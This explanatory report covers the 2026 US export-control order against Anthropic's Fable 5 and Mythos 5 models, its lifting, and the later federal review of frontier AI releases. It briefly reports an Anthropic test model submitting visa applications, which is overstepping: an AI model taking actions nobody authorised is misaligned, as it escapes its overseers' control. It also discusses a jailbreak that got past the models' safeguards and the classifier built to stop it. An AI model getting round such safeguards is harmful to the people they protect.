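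Companies can also bring constitutional claims, since courts assume that Congress has not barred such claims unless it has done so very clearly. A First Amendment claim might have been possible, but a customer's due process claim would have been weaker. In 1980 the Supreme Court held that residents of a nursing home had no right to a hearing before the government stopped paying for care there, because the government had acted against the home and harmed the residents only indirectly. The government could have made the same argument about Legion's American staff, whom the order did not cover.

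Because the order was a private letter, Anthropic was the company best placed to sue, but it had good reasons not to. It was negotiating with the officials who could lift the order, and it had recently filed confidentially to go public, so it needed a quick solution more than a legal precedent. It could have appealed within BIS, but those appeals go to the under secretary, who works for Lutnick. It could also have ignored the letter and argued, if prosecuted, that it had exported nothing, but its executives would have risked prison.

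Customers had to rely on Anthropic's description and on leaks to find out what the order required. They were also unlikely to get a final court ruling while it was in force, because the government normally has 60 days just to answer a complaint, more than three times as long as the order lasted.

### The June 26 letter

Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief compute officer, met Lutnick and other senior officials during the negotiations. The officials told the company they would lift the restrictions once it had dealt with the government's security concerns, according to Bloomberg reporting carried by Fortune (2026).

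Both times Lutnick eased the order, he did so in a letter to Brown. In Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Legion's lawyers took this as a sign that the two sides had bypassed Amodei, whom the administration had criticised, in their negotiations. That is plausible because Amodei's calls with officials on June 12 had gone badly.

In the June 26 letter, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of trusted partners and their foreign employees. The list included more than 100 American institutions, among them large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Anthropic's foreign employees could also use Mythos 5 again.

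Lutnick wrote that the talks had "yielded significant progress" and that Commerce had evaluated the risk of the models reaching the wrong people. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reported that he could still change the list "at any time". He did not explain what Anthropic had done to satisfy him.

The restrictions on Fable 5 did not change, so on paper a Canadian engineer at Anthropic could now work with Mythos 5, the less protected version, but needed a licence for Fable 5, the safer one. Releasing Mythos 5 first still made some sense, because officials could check a list of 100 organisations. Fable 5 was open to almost anyone, so the government had to rely on the safeguards that Amazon's researchers had bypassed.

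OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same day to its own short list of partners, at the government's request.

### The June 30 letter

Four days later, Lutnick removed the licence requirement for both models. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to tell it about malicious activity. In the letter, as quoted by Spencer Fane, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose controls "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments".

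On June 26 Lutnick had mentioned only a change of circumstances. By June 30 the threat also depended on Anthropic's conduct, including how it handled unreleased models. Spencer Fane noted that Lutnick had not defined what would count as a breach or promised Anthropic a hearing before he acted. The law firm had represented a company suing over the order, but its criticism seems fair, because Anthropic could think it was keeping a promise to "work with" the government while Lutnick disagreed.

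According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with US interests. That is a much broader aim than fixing one jailbreak.

Spencer Fane counted 18 days of shutdown, while McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, counted 19. The figure depends on whether the count ends when Lutnick lifted the controls or when customers could use Fable 5 again. 9to5Mac's *Claude Fable* reported that the model was back by the afternoon of July 1.

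| What is counted | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence requirement for Mythos 5, listed organisations | June 12 | June 26 | 14 days |
| Licence requirement for Fable 5, and for Mythos 5 elsewhere | June 12 | June 30 | 18 days |
| Fable 5 unavailable to the public | June 12 | July 1 | About 19 days |

### What Anthropic changed

The main technical change was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests or answers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that the classifier stopped the technique Amazon had found more than 99 per cent of the time. The company said that in the remaining cases Fable 5 might reveal some information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic tells the user and sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

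Anthropic had already set its classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless. For example, a programmer might ask Fable 5 to find security flaws in a program only to fix them, but a hacker could make the same request. The company called this extra blocking a "safety margin" and said that Amazon's technique had got past it but not past the blocks on more dangerous requests.

The new classifier made this problem worse for honest users. Anthropic admitted that the classifier blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. This was to be expected, since the company had described the jailbreak as little more than asking the model to read a program's code and fix its flaws, which programmers do every day.

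Anthropic also invited outside researchers to report new jailbreaks and said it would create a team to monitor reports around the clock. It began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft rates severity by how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it.

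A scale like this might have helped on June 12, when Anthropic and the officials argued about whether the jailbreak was narrow. Amazon's finding would score low on the first test if Anthropic was right that weaker models could do the same things, but high on the first two tests if the officials were right. The two sides would still have disagreed about the facts, but they would have known which experiments could settle the argument.

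The company made four broader commitments to the government:

- It would give officials early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, together with their safeguards, and assign staff to help test them.
- It would tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its threat reports before publishing them.
- It would provide staff and computing power for joint research.
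- It would help develop a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic said the commitments combined existing work with new proposals, and that it had been working with the government on pre-release tests for nearly two years. It did not say how long officials would have to test a model or what would happen if they objected to its release. The company called for the rules to become law and apply equally to all frontier developers.

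### Did the shutdown make anyone safer?

The administration could fairly claim it got results. Less than three weeks after officials first called Anthropic, the company had blocked the technique, expanded its monitoring and promised the government more information. If the jailbreak was as serious as officials believed, the shutdown also kept hackers from using it while Anthropic worked on a fix. Commerce spokesman Benno Kass emphasised to Semafor how quickly the department had acted.

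But Anthropic would probably have fixed the problem anyway. Amazon had already reported it to the company, which in the month before launch had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable 5's safeguards. The shutdown may have sped up the repair, though it is hard to know by how much.

The security benefit also depends on what hackers could do with other models. Anthropic tested several on the tasks in Amazon's report. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws as Fable 5. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too, including its own small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, a Chinese intelligence officer could have done those tasks with a Chinese model instead of Fable 5.

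Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the result also had independent support. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane. Anthropic also said that researchers at CAISI, Commerce's testing centre, had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought that about the old safeguards, it is hard to see why the government had to stop everyone from using the model, unless it had evidence it did not share.

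The way the order ended also casts doubt on its stated reason. Lutnick had warned that foreign military intelligence might obtain the models. A better classifier may make Fable 5 less useful to a spy, but it does not stop the spy from opening an account, and the changes Anthropic announced did not include nationality checks. The government therefore seems to have cared more about the model's safeguards than about who was using it.

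Meanwhile, defenders lost the use of Mythos 5 to find security flaws before hackers did. The approved American members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for sharing the model with selected organisations, lost access for about two weeks. They had used it for only three days, however, and those that still had the earlier Mythos Preview could presumably have reduced the damage by going back to it.

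Some of the disruption came from Anthropic's own decision to switch the models off for Americans too. Reddie suggested that this decision might also have served a political purpose, but the company had few safe alternatives that Friday evening.

### Allies and foreign competitors

Governments friendly to the United States also lost access. The Next Web reported that the order cut off Britain's AI Security Institute while it was evaluating the models. This interrupted work by some of the people most likely to find further jailbreaks.

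The G7 leaders met in Évian, France, a few days after the order. The State of AI, a news site, reported that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, cited the shutdown before the summit and that Europeans renewed their calls for "AI sovereignty", meaning less dependence on foreign technology. Semafor reported that European officials and other allies were frustrated at depending on decisions made in Washington.

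They had more reason to complain after the June 26 letter, in which Lutnick approved American institutions first. He removed the licence requirement for everyone on June 30, but Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on when to give Mythos 5 to its other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones. A British bank in the programme no longer needed a licence from Commerce, but in practice it still had to wait for Anthropic and the US government to agree.

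The shutdown also gave foreign AI companies a selling point, since a customer of a French or Chinese developer would not lose its model because of a letter from Lutnick to Anthropic. It is too early to tell how many customers will switch for this reason, and those who do might have to accept a weaker model.

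## Former export-control officials as critics, lawyers and company staff

BIS did not publish the June 12 letter or the reasoning behind it. Commentators had only Anthropic's description of the letter until Bloomberg published the text on June 16, according to Harvard Law Review. Several people who then explained the order to the public had worked on export controls or AI policy in government and by 2026 had jobs at research institutes, law firms and technology companies.

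Early commentary was partly guesswork. A Just Security essay correctly identified ECRA as the likely statute, but it described is-informed letters as a power over activities linked to weapons of mass destruction, and Lutnick had cited a different ground. The essay asked Commerce to end the speculation by saying what the threat was, how Anthropic could remove it, and whether other models might face similar restrictions.

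The four House members who questioned Lutnick on June 18 also needed help. They wrote that they had relied on public accounts and "discussions with relevant experts" (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

### Critics from both administrations

Alasdair Phillips-Robins advised Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, on AI, chips and export controls from 2023 to 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Alasdair Phillips-Robins*. He was a fellow at Carnegie, a research institute, when the order came out, but has since left. In *Why Commerce’s Anthropic export letter may be legally flawed* (Phillips-Robins, 2026), he first objected that there was no export to restrict. He also correctly guessed that Anthropic might prefer to settle the matter out of court.

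He thought the letter was "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all", according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*. He said export law was not "a roving license to ban unsafe products" and that the administration should work with Congress on new laws.

Chris McGuire worked on AI and chips at the State Department and the White House, and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, another research institute. He was more sympathetic to the government when he spoke to Schneider (2026) in *Emergency Pod*, though he had not yet seen the letter. He credited the administration with recognising that powerful models need regulation, but objected that it had acted without first telling companies what they could and could not do. He thought other developers would now wonder whether they would receive an is-informed letter as soon as someone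 found a flaw in any sufficiently powerful model.

McGuire said there were probably ways to regulate API access through export controls, so he was less certain than Phillips-Robins that Commerce had gone beyond its powers. But he recalled that the Biden administration had generally exempted its controls on emerging technology from the deemed-export rules because it worried about the effect on American business.

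He also used the episode to argue for stricter chip controls on China. In his view, a government that spends a year on a single rule, as Biden's did on the AI Diffusion Rule, needs a large technological lead. He complained that Canadians could not use Anthropic's models while loopholes let advanced chips go to China.

Dean Ball, who was a senior policy adviser on AI in Trump's White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made a similar comparison. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that he called the order "baffling" because the administration was loosening chip controls on China while cutting off close allies from Anthropic's models.

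Ball also thought the order undermined Trump's programme for exporting American AI. He said it showed that the strategy behind the programme was "no longer relevant to decision makers", according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026). The White House replied that it was balancing innovation with national security.

William Reinsch, a former head of BIS, saw risks in both strict and loose export controls. In *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), he warned that strict controls push buyers towards foreign products and encourage other countries to develop them. He said this had already happened with night-vision equipment and commercial satellites. But he thought that if the United States exported its technology freely, some of it would inevitably reach China and Russia. He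 expected Anthropic to satisfy the government with better safeguards, but doubted that any such fix would be permanent.

Reinsch recommended *The Department of Commerce Restricted Access to Anthropic's Latest Models*, an explainer on the order and what would come next. Kate Koren and Kevin Kurland, who served at BIS more recently than Reinsch, wrote it with their CSIS colleague Aalok Mehta. Koren had been acting director of the BIS office that evaluates technology. Bloomberg, Fortune and the New York Post cited her in the second half of June, according to CSIS's *Kate Koren*.

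### Former officials who defended the order

Fewer former officials seem to have defended the order in public. The most prominent was David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Bracy reported that Sacks said the administration valued Anthropic's abilities and thought the company could easily resolve the issue. But Sacks was not an export-control specialist and was still advising Trump. Another former Trump official, whom Fox Business did not name, said the president is friendly to business up to a point but will force changes on a company that is slow to deal with a problem.

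Alan Rozenshtein, the former Justice Department adviser, defended the order's legal basis more carefully in Lawfare. But he wrote before the letter's text was public, so he could not consider how poorly the military-intelligence rule fits a worldwide order.

Nazak Nikakhtar, who carried out the duties of BIS's under secretary during Trump's first term and is now a partner at the law firm Wiley Rein, had defended a similar method two months earlier. She praised Kessler for replacing Biden's country-wide limits on chip exports with confidential requirements set case by case, which she considered stricter. She was talking about chip deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Her reasoning could also support a private letter to an AI company if officials fitted the terms to the risk, but they hardly did so in Lutnick's worldwide letter.

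### Departures from BIS

Nikakhtar's comments appeared in a Bloomberg investigation of BIS, which Transport Topics reprinted as *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. By April 2026 the agency had lost 101 employees since 2024, or 19 per cent of its staff. In Export Administration, the part of BIS that handles licences and most of the rules, 10 of the 12 most senior posts had changed hands since the start of 2025. At least 15 licensing officers had left, and the office that worked with allies on export controls had no staff.

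Many of the senior people found jobs where companies or researchers could use their knowledge of the rules.

| Official | Post at BIS | Left | New employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matthew Borman | Senior career official for export controls | Spring 2025 | Akin Gump, a law firm |
| Chris Chamberlain | Senior adviser on chip controls | By July 2025 | Morrison Foerster, a law firm |
| Dan Clutch | Former acting director of export enforcement | By August 2025 | Caterpillar, a machinery maker |
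| Kevin Kurland | Senior career official for enforcement and technology security | December 2025 | Beacon Global Strategies, a consultancy, and CSIS |
| Kate Koren | Acting director of technology evaluation | By January 2026 | CSIS |
| Liz Cannon | Head of the office for foreign technology risks | Early 2026 | Hogan Lovells, a law firm |
| Jason Lebowitz | Senior counsel in the Commerce legal office that advises BIS | By May 2026 | Morrison Foerster |

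Some of these officials did not leave entirely by choice. *Trump administration pushes out official whose unit banned Chinese vehicles, sources say* (Freifeld and Shepardson, 2026) reported that the administration had pushed out both Cannon and Borman. Borman had joined Commerce in 1992 and spent more than two decades as a deputy assistant secretary, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Kurland had been at BIS for 28 years.

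A person familiar with the agency told Bloomberg that many of those who left were disgruntled and did not want to change how they worked. The same person blamed the fall in the number of licences processed partly on a 43-day government shutdown and a drop in applications. BIS planned to add 100 staff by July. On July 29 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the agency how many people had left and how many it had replaced. She wrote in her letter that BIS had taken an average of 62 days to process a licence application in 2025, up from 38 in 2023 (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

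### Whether lost expertise affected the letter

Former officials and industry representatives warned in early 2025 that the departures could make it harder for BIS to write complicated rules, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Led by Project 2025 Contributors, BIS Resumes Certain Licenses* (2025). Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown University analyst, told Bloomberg that the agency was also less able to anticipate the unintended consequences of new controls. The June letter looks like an example, since it applied to Americans abroad and to Anthropic's own researchers. But no public evidence shows who drafted it or which BIS staff saw it first. Phillips-Robins criticised the drafting but did not blame the staff losses.

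In *Management Matters*, a CSIS column about BIS's leadership, Reinsch wrote that the agency had told staff not to maintain contact with private industry and had let its technical advisory committees lie dormant. BIS might also have lost knowledge this way. Officials who talked regularly to AI companies might have known that Anthropic could not easily sort its users by nationality.

The speed of the decision could explain the letter's flaws equally well. Officials had about a day to fit a new kind of control into old regulations, and even an experienced team might have struggled to do that. The letter's breadth may also have been deliberate, since some officials wanted the models withdrawn altogether.

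More staff would not have helped if the agency's leaders ignored staff advice. Bloomberg reported that career staff had warned Kessler that a 2025 rule on subsidiaries of blacklisted companies would be hard to implement. He went ahead, China retaliated by restricting rare-earth magnets, and the administration soon suspended the rule. The person familiar with the agency disputed this account, including the claim that staff had warned Kessler.

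### Jobs at AI companies

Two days after Axios published Ball's criticism of the order, he announced that he was joining OpenAI, Anthropic's main American rival. He would lead a new team called Strategic Futures and work on the company's AI policy and internal governance, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026).

Paul Christiano, who worked at CAISI under Biden and Trump, has joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. He is also a non-voting observer on the company's board. CAISI tests OpenAI's models, and the foundation's announcement describes his job there in the present tense.

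Anthropic has recruited from both parties. Tarun Chhabra came from Biden's National Security Council. In February 2026, the company appointed Chris Liddell, a deputy White House chief of staff in Trump's first term, to its board (Anthropic, 2026). The order still came four months later. In August, Anthropic named Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar its first chief global affairs officer (Dastin, 2026, *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*).

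People also move from companies into government. Cannon came to Commerce from Microsoft in 2024. Robert Blair went the other way, moving from directing policy in the commerce secretary's office to government affairs at Microsoft in 2021 and then to the consultancy WestExec, according to WestExec's *Robert Blair*.

### What the ethics rules allow

Section 207 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code is the main federal law on what officials can do after leaving government. It permanently bars them from contacting the government on someone else's behalf to influence a specific case, contract or licence that they personally and substantially worked on. The ban lasts two years if they did not work on the matter in that way but it was under their responsibility during their last year. Senior officials must also generally wait a year before lobbying their old department about anything.

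General regulations usually do not count as specific matters, so someone who helped write the AI Diffusion Rule could usually represent a company subject to it after any waiting period. A letter to one company probably does count. If so, an official who worked on the June 12 letter could not later join Anthropic and ask Commerce to change it.

That official could usually still advise Anthropic behind the scenes, because these bans apply to contacts with the government. Lawyers face stricter professional rules, which generally bar them from working on a matter they handled in government unless the agency consents.

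Serving officials face a different restriction under section 208, which bars those who sit on an outside organisation's board from taking part in government matters that affect its finances, unless they have an exemption or waiver. If Christiano still works at CAISI, this would normally bar him from decisions that could affect the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI.

None of these rules stops former officials from criticising an order in public, as long as they do not reveal classified or other protected information. The rules also do not require them to name their clients when they talk to a journalist.

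### Independent scrutiny or advocacy

Phillips-Robins and McGuire both served in the Biden administration, whose AI rules Trump had abandoned, so they had some reason to find fault with Trump's. Phillips-Robins's view that using a chatbot is not an export matches Biden's policy, which did not restrict API access. It also matches the guidance BIS had given cloud companies since 2009, and anyone can check his argument against the regulations. Ball objected too, and loyalty to Biden does not explain his objection.

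Ball was about to join OpenAI when Axios identified him on June 16 only as a former Trump adviser. Readers could have judged his comments better if they had known this. His criticism did not obviously serve OpenAI's commercial interests, since the company might have gained customers while Fable 5 was unavailable, but every leading developer had reason to fear a similar letter.

Law firms have reason to be more cautious. Their clients need licences from BIS, and Kessler reportedly insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every one, so a lawyer who attacked the agency might worry about a client's application. This may be why some of the bluntest criticism came from research institutes. Among the lawyers, Chamberlain has advised on chip-industry mergers and Asian data centres since leaving BIS, according to Morrison Foerster (2026). The firm's announcement of his move to Singapore does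 not mention the Anthropic order.

Government experience helped former officials explain what the letter meant and how BIS normally works. It was less useful for judging whether the jailbreak justified such a fast response, because that depended on technical evidence the government had not released. McGuire said he did not know whether the problem needed fixing within half a day or could have waited for more discussion.

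## Late June to December 2026: who decides on model releases now

On June 26, 2026, the day Lutnick began to ease the order against Anthropic, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of customers instead of the public. The Trump administration had asked for the limited release but had not used export-control law to require it. In August the administration finished a framework for reviewing such models and kept it secret, and in October it set up a task force on AI. A company can still legally release a model in the United States without permission, but it knows that Commerce may restrict its exports if it ignores the government's requests.

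### The request to OpenAI

The request that OpenAI limit its next model release came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, led by Sean Cairncross, and the White House science office, led by Michael Kratsios. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model on June 24 with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved it.

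Officials had acted against Fable 5 after Amazon found a jailbreak, but no similar discovery seems to have prompted the request to OpenAI. A source told Axios that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's own tests support the comparison. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of exploiting software flaws while producing about a third as much output. Sol also found bugs in Chromium and Firefox, but did not turn them into a complete attack on its own.

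This reason was broader than the one for the Anthropic order, which concerned a jailbreak that Anthropic could try to fix. The request to OpenAI was based on its model's hacking ability, which OpenAI could hardly remove. If capability alone is enough to justify a request, every leading developer can expect a similar one.

Accounts differ on who chose the first customers. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reported that the administration would approve them case by case, using unpublished criteria. OpenAI said only that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, which may mean that officials saw the list but could not reject anyone on it.

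OpenAI complied, but said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from developers, cyber defenders and partners abroad. Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati reported in *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model* that the episode also added to the industry's confusion about when the government wanted to review a model.

CAISI, Commerce's testing centre, then ran further tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On July 8, Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the administration had given the company a "green light". OpenAI released the models to the public the next day. Smillie's *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.* (2026) reported that Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with Lutnick,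 Bessent and other officials, but did not say what they were.

Altman wrote that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. The request therefore delayed the public release by 13 days, while the order against Anthropic kept Fable 5 offline for about 19 days.

### How a request differs from a licence requirement

OpenAI could have refused and released GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26 without violating any known export requirement. After June 12, however, Anthropic could have faced penalties for letting a single German customer use Fable 5 without a licence, if access to a model counts as an export.

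But Lutnick could have sent OpenAI a similar letter the same evening. OpenAI would then have had to sort its users by nationality or withdraw the model from everyone, with no end date. A preview of a couple of weeks was much less disruptive. There is no public evidence that anyone threatened OpenAI with a letter, but what had happened to Anthropic made an explicit threat unnecessary.

OpenAI might have accepted some delay even if Lutnick had never written to Anthropic. Axios' source said the company had already been working with the government on the release before Anthropic switched off its models.

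A government request can limit access for more people than export law does. Lutnick's letter did not formally restrict Americans in the United States, but the government asked OpenAI to limit the entire release, so most Americans had to wait too.

A request also gives a company fewer rights. When OpenAI negotiated over GPT-5.6, it had no right to the reasons, deadlines and appeals that come with a licence application. Its customers had no order to challenge in court, whereas Legion could at least sue over Lutnick's letter. But OpenAI and the government finished their informal talks in less than two weeks, far less time than BIS usually takes to process a licence application.

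### The August framework

Executive Order 14409 gave officials until August 1 to design a voluntary review of frontier models. On August 3, a White House official said the framework was complete but would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

The next day, the White House discussed the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and others. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to it. Forlini (2026) wrote that the White House had no plans to publish the framework, so most of what the public knows comes from people who attended the meetings or heard about them.

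These people told Axios that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. But Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) found no clear definition of "state-of-the-art", so a company whose model is slightly weaker than its rivals' might not know whether the government expects to review it.

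The government was expected to get access to a model up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). It was unclear which trusted partners would get a model early or whether they could include foreign governments. This matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute lost access to Anthropic's models in June while evaluating them.

The Treasury and the NSA share the classified tests with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security. The NSA director must also consult CISA's director before deciding that a model is covered, according to the law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026).

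Some of these agencies are better prepared than others. Horizon, an organisation that places technical experts in government, described the NSA in its guide *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* as having some of the government's deepest technical talent in cybersecurity. CISA had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director.

CAISI has the most experience testing models with their developers, but the order does not mention it. Before Trump signed the order, officials told CAISI to take down an announcement of new testing agreements, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. Officials later told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its reviews while they carried out the order, Gizmodo wrote, citing the Wall Street Journal. CAISI still tested GPT-5.6, so it kept at least some of its testing work.

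### What the government will not release

The tests and the threshold for covering a model are classified, and officials share the threshold with developers only "as appropriate". The framework is not classified, according to The Next Web, but the White House has kept it private.

Keeping the tests secret makes sense because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to fail them, and a hacker could learn which attacks worry the government most. These risks do not explain why the public cannot know how long a review lasts, which agency a company should contact or whether the company can object to the result.

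Secrecy could also undermine the framework. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported fears that companies the White House had not briefed would not take part because they knew too little about the review. These companies include smaller developers, and the government may know less about their models than about OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

On August 7 Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, filed FOIA requests for the framework's text, the names of the participants and the legal authority behind it. It sent one of the requests to BIS (Protect Democracy, *Combined FOIA Requests*, 2026). On September 1 it sued the Commerce and Treasury departments and the two White House offices that had made the request to OpenAI (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026).

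Protect Democracy objected in its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) that officials were applying the framework "pursuant to unknown legal authorities". If the framework is truly voluntary, the government may not need much authority, since anyone can ask a company to cooperate, but it would need a legal basis to punish a company that refused. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

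### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The other leaders are Emil Michael, a vice chair and the Pentagon's chief technology officer; Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; and Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in 2025. Vice President JD Vance and Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

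The task force has no statutory authority, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. It cannot require a licence or fine a company, but its members can use the powers of their own offices or press colleagues to use theirs.

The White House's AI task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on October 15. That gave it 120 days, until about February 12, 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI, according to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. The task force asked the president's council of science and technology advisers for a report on risks to cybersecurity and infrastructure, risks from biology and other dual-use applications, and risks in "model control and accountability".

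That council is not a neutral choice, partly because its co-chair, David Sacks, opposed the first version of Trump's June order. Horizon also lists Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and the technology investor Marc Andreessen as council members. Both know the industry well, but their companies and investments could gain or lose from the rules the council recommends.

According to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting. But its leaders warned companies that week not to expect tolerance for late incident reports or inadequate fixes. Their first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Michael will build a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks early.

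Clayton and Cairncross will run a working group on the accord that AI chief executives signed with Trump in September. Trump calls the accord "morally binding", which suggests it is not legally binding. Daws (2026) reported in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that six frontier developers were involved and that Clayton might let the industry set up a body to write its own safety and security standards. Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees a similar body for stockbrokers. The brokers' body works under a statute and can punish its members. An AI version would probably need similar powers to restrain a company that ignored it.

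The task force left Commerce's powers in place. Lutnick is not one of the task force's four leaders, but he can still restrict exports through BIS, and CAISI remains part of Commerce. Clayton's influence over the NSA comes mainly from his other job, overseeing the intelligence agencies. The NSA director still decides which models the review covers. A company that finds a jailbreak may therefore have to deal with several offices. Anthropic, for example, promised in June to tell the government quickly about serious jailbreaks, before Michael began planning his own system.

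### Michael's defence of export controls

The day after the meeting, Michael told The Information that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports that he cited earlier limits on encryption exports and on foreign nationals' use of technology. He added that the executive branch had many other tools, including Justice Department enforcement.

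Michael cited Anthropic as an example, saying it had refused to pull back a model after the government learned of a jailbreak and was under export controls within two hours. This may fit the known timeline if he was counting from a refusal at about 3:20 p.m., since Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21. But Anthropic denied refusing to fix the problem, and another official had described hours of begging.

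Kessler had told Congress in July that the June order was based on the risk of the model spreading. Michael went further and presented export controls as a way to deal with companies that do not cooperate. The two reasons can overlap, because a company may create a national security risk by refusing to withdraw a dangerous model. They differ if a company refuses a request about a safe model or simply annoys officials. Its lawyers could then quote Michael to argue that the stated security reason was only an excuse.

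The encryption precedent is also weaker than Michael suggested. The encryption controls were public rules for every exporter, and they covered copies of software that people wanted to send abroad or publish. Lutnick's order came in a private letter to one company, whose customers never received a copy of the model.

Michael is responsible for the government's relationship with the AI companies, but he works for the department that blacklisted Anthropic. He said in the interview that Anthropic's return to the Pentagon was not up for discussion. This gives the company reason to worry about how he would judge its cooperation, though it does not prove that he would treat Anthropic unfairly.

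By early December there was no public sign of a second letter restricting an AI model, or of the new rules on frontier models that Kessler had said he expected. BIS keeps such letters private, so another could exist, though one that shut down a popular model would be hard to hide.

### Who decides what

The table below separates the decisions that officials and companies now make. Its entries on the review come from Trump's order because the framework is secret.

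| Decision | Who assesses | Who advises | Who signs or decides | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the review covers a model | NSA, Treasury and CISA | National cyber director, White House science office and others | NSA director | NSA director or the president; no known appeal for the company |
| Whether to release a model | The developer, sometimes with government testers | Officials, if the developer consults them | The developer | The developer |
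| Whether to require an export licence by letter | Commerce, including CAISI according to Kessler | Other departments, if Commerce asks them | Commerce Secretary or BIS | Commerce or the president; a court only in rare cases |
| Whether to grant an export licence | BIS | Defense, Energy and State | BIS, or a committee if departments disagree | More senior committees, then the president |
| Whether to change the general policy | The president's science and technology advisers | Super Intelligence Force | The president, within existing law | The president or Congress |

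As the second row shows, OpenAI alone formally decided when to release GPT-5.6. In practice, it waited while CAISI tested the model and OpenAI's chief executive negotiated with two cabinet members. Trump may also decide the most important cases himself, as he reportedly did on June 12.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

After the order against Anthropic, it was unclear whether the government had singled out one company or adopted a policy for the whole industry. *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026), published three days after the limited release, argues that the request to OpenAI settled that question.

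Adam Conner made the longest case for this view in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. He conceded that no single step creates a licensing system, but argued that the steps together do. In his view, the administration now decides what standards the most powerful models must meet, who gets them early and when companies may release them. He thought OpenAI had agreed to the request partly because it had seen what happened to Anthropic.

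Conner was especially worried about favouritism. The government could secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democrats. It could also delay one company's model while clearing one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. He gave no evidence that either had happened, but he argued that outsiders could not find out if it did. The secrecy of the framework supports his argument.

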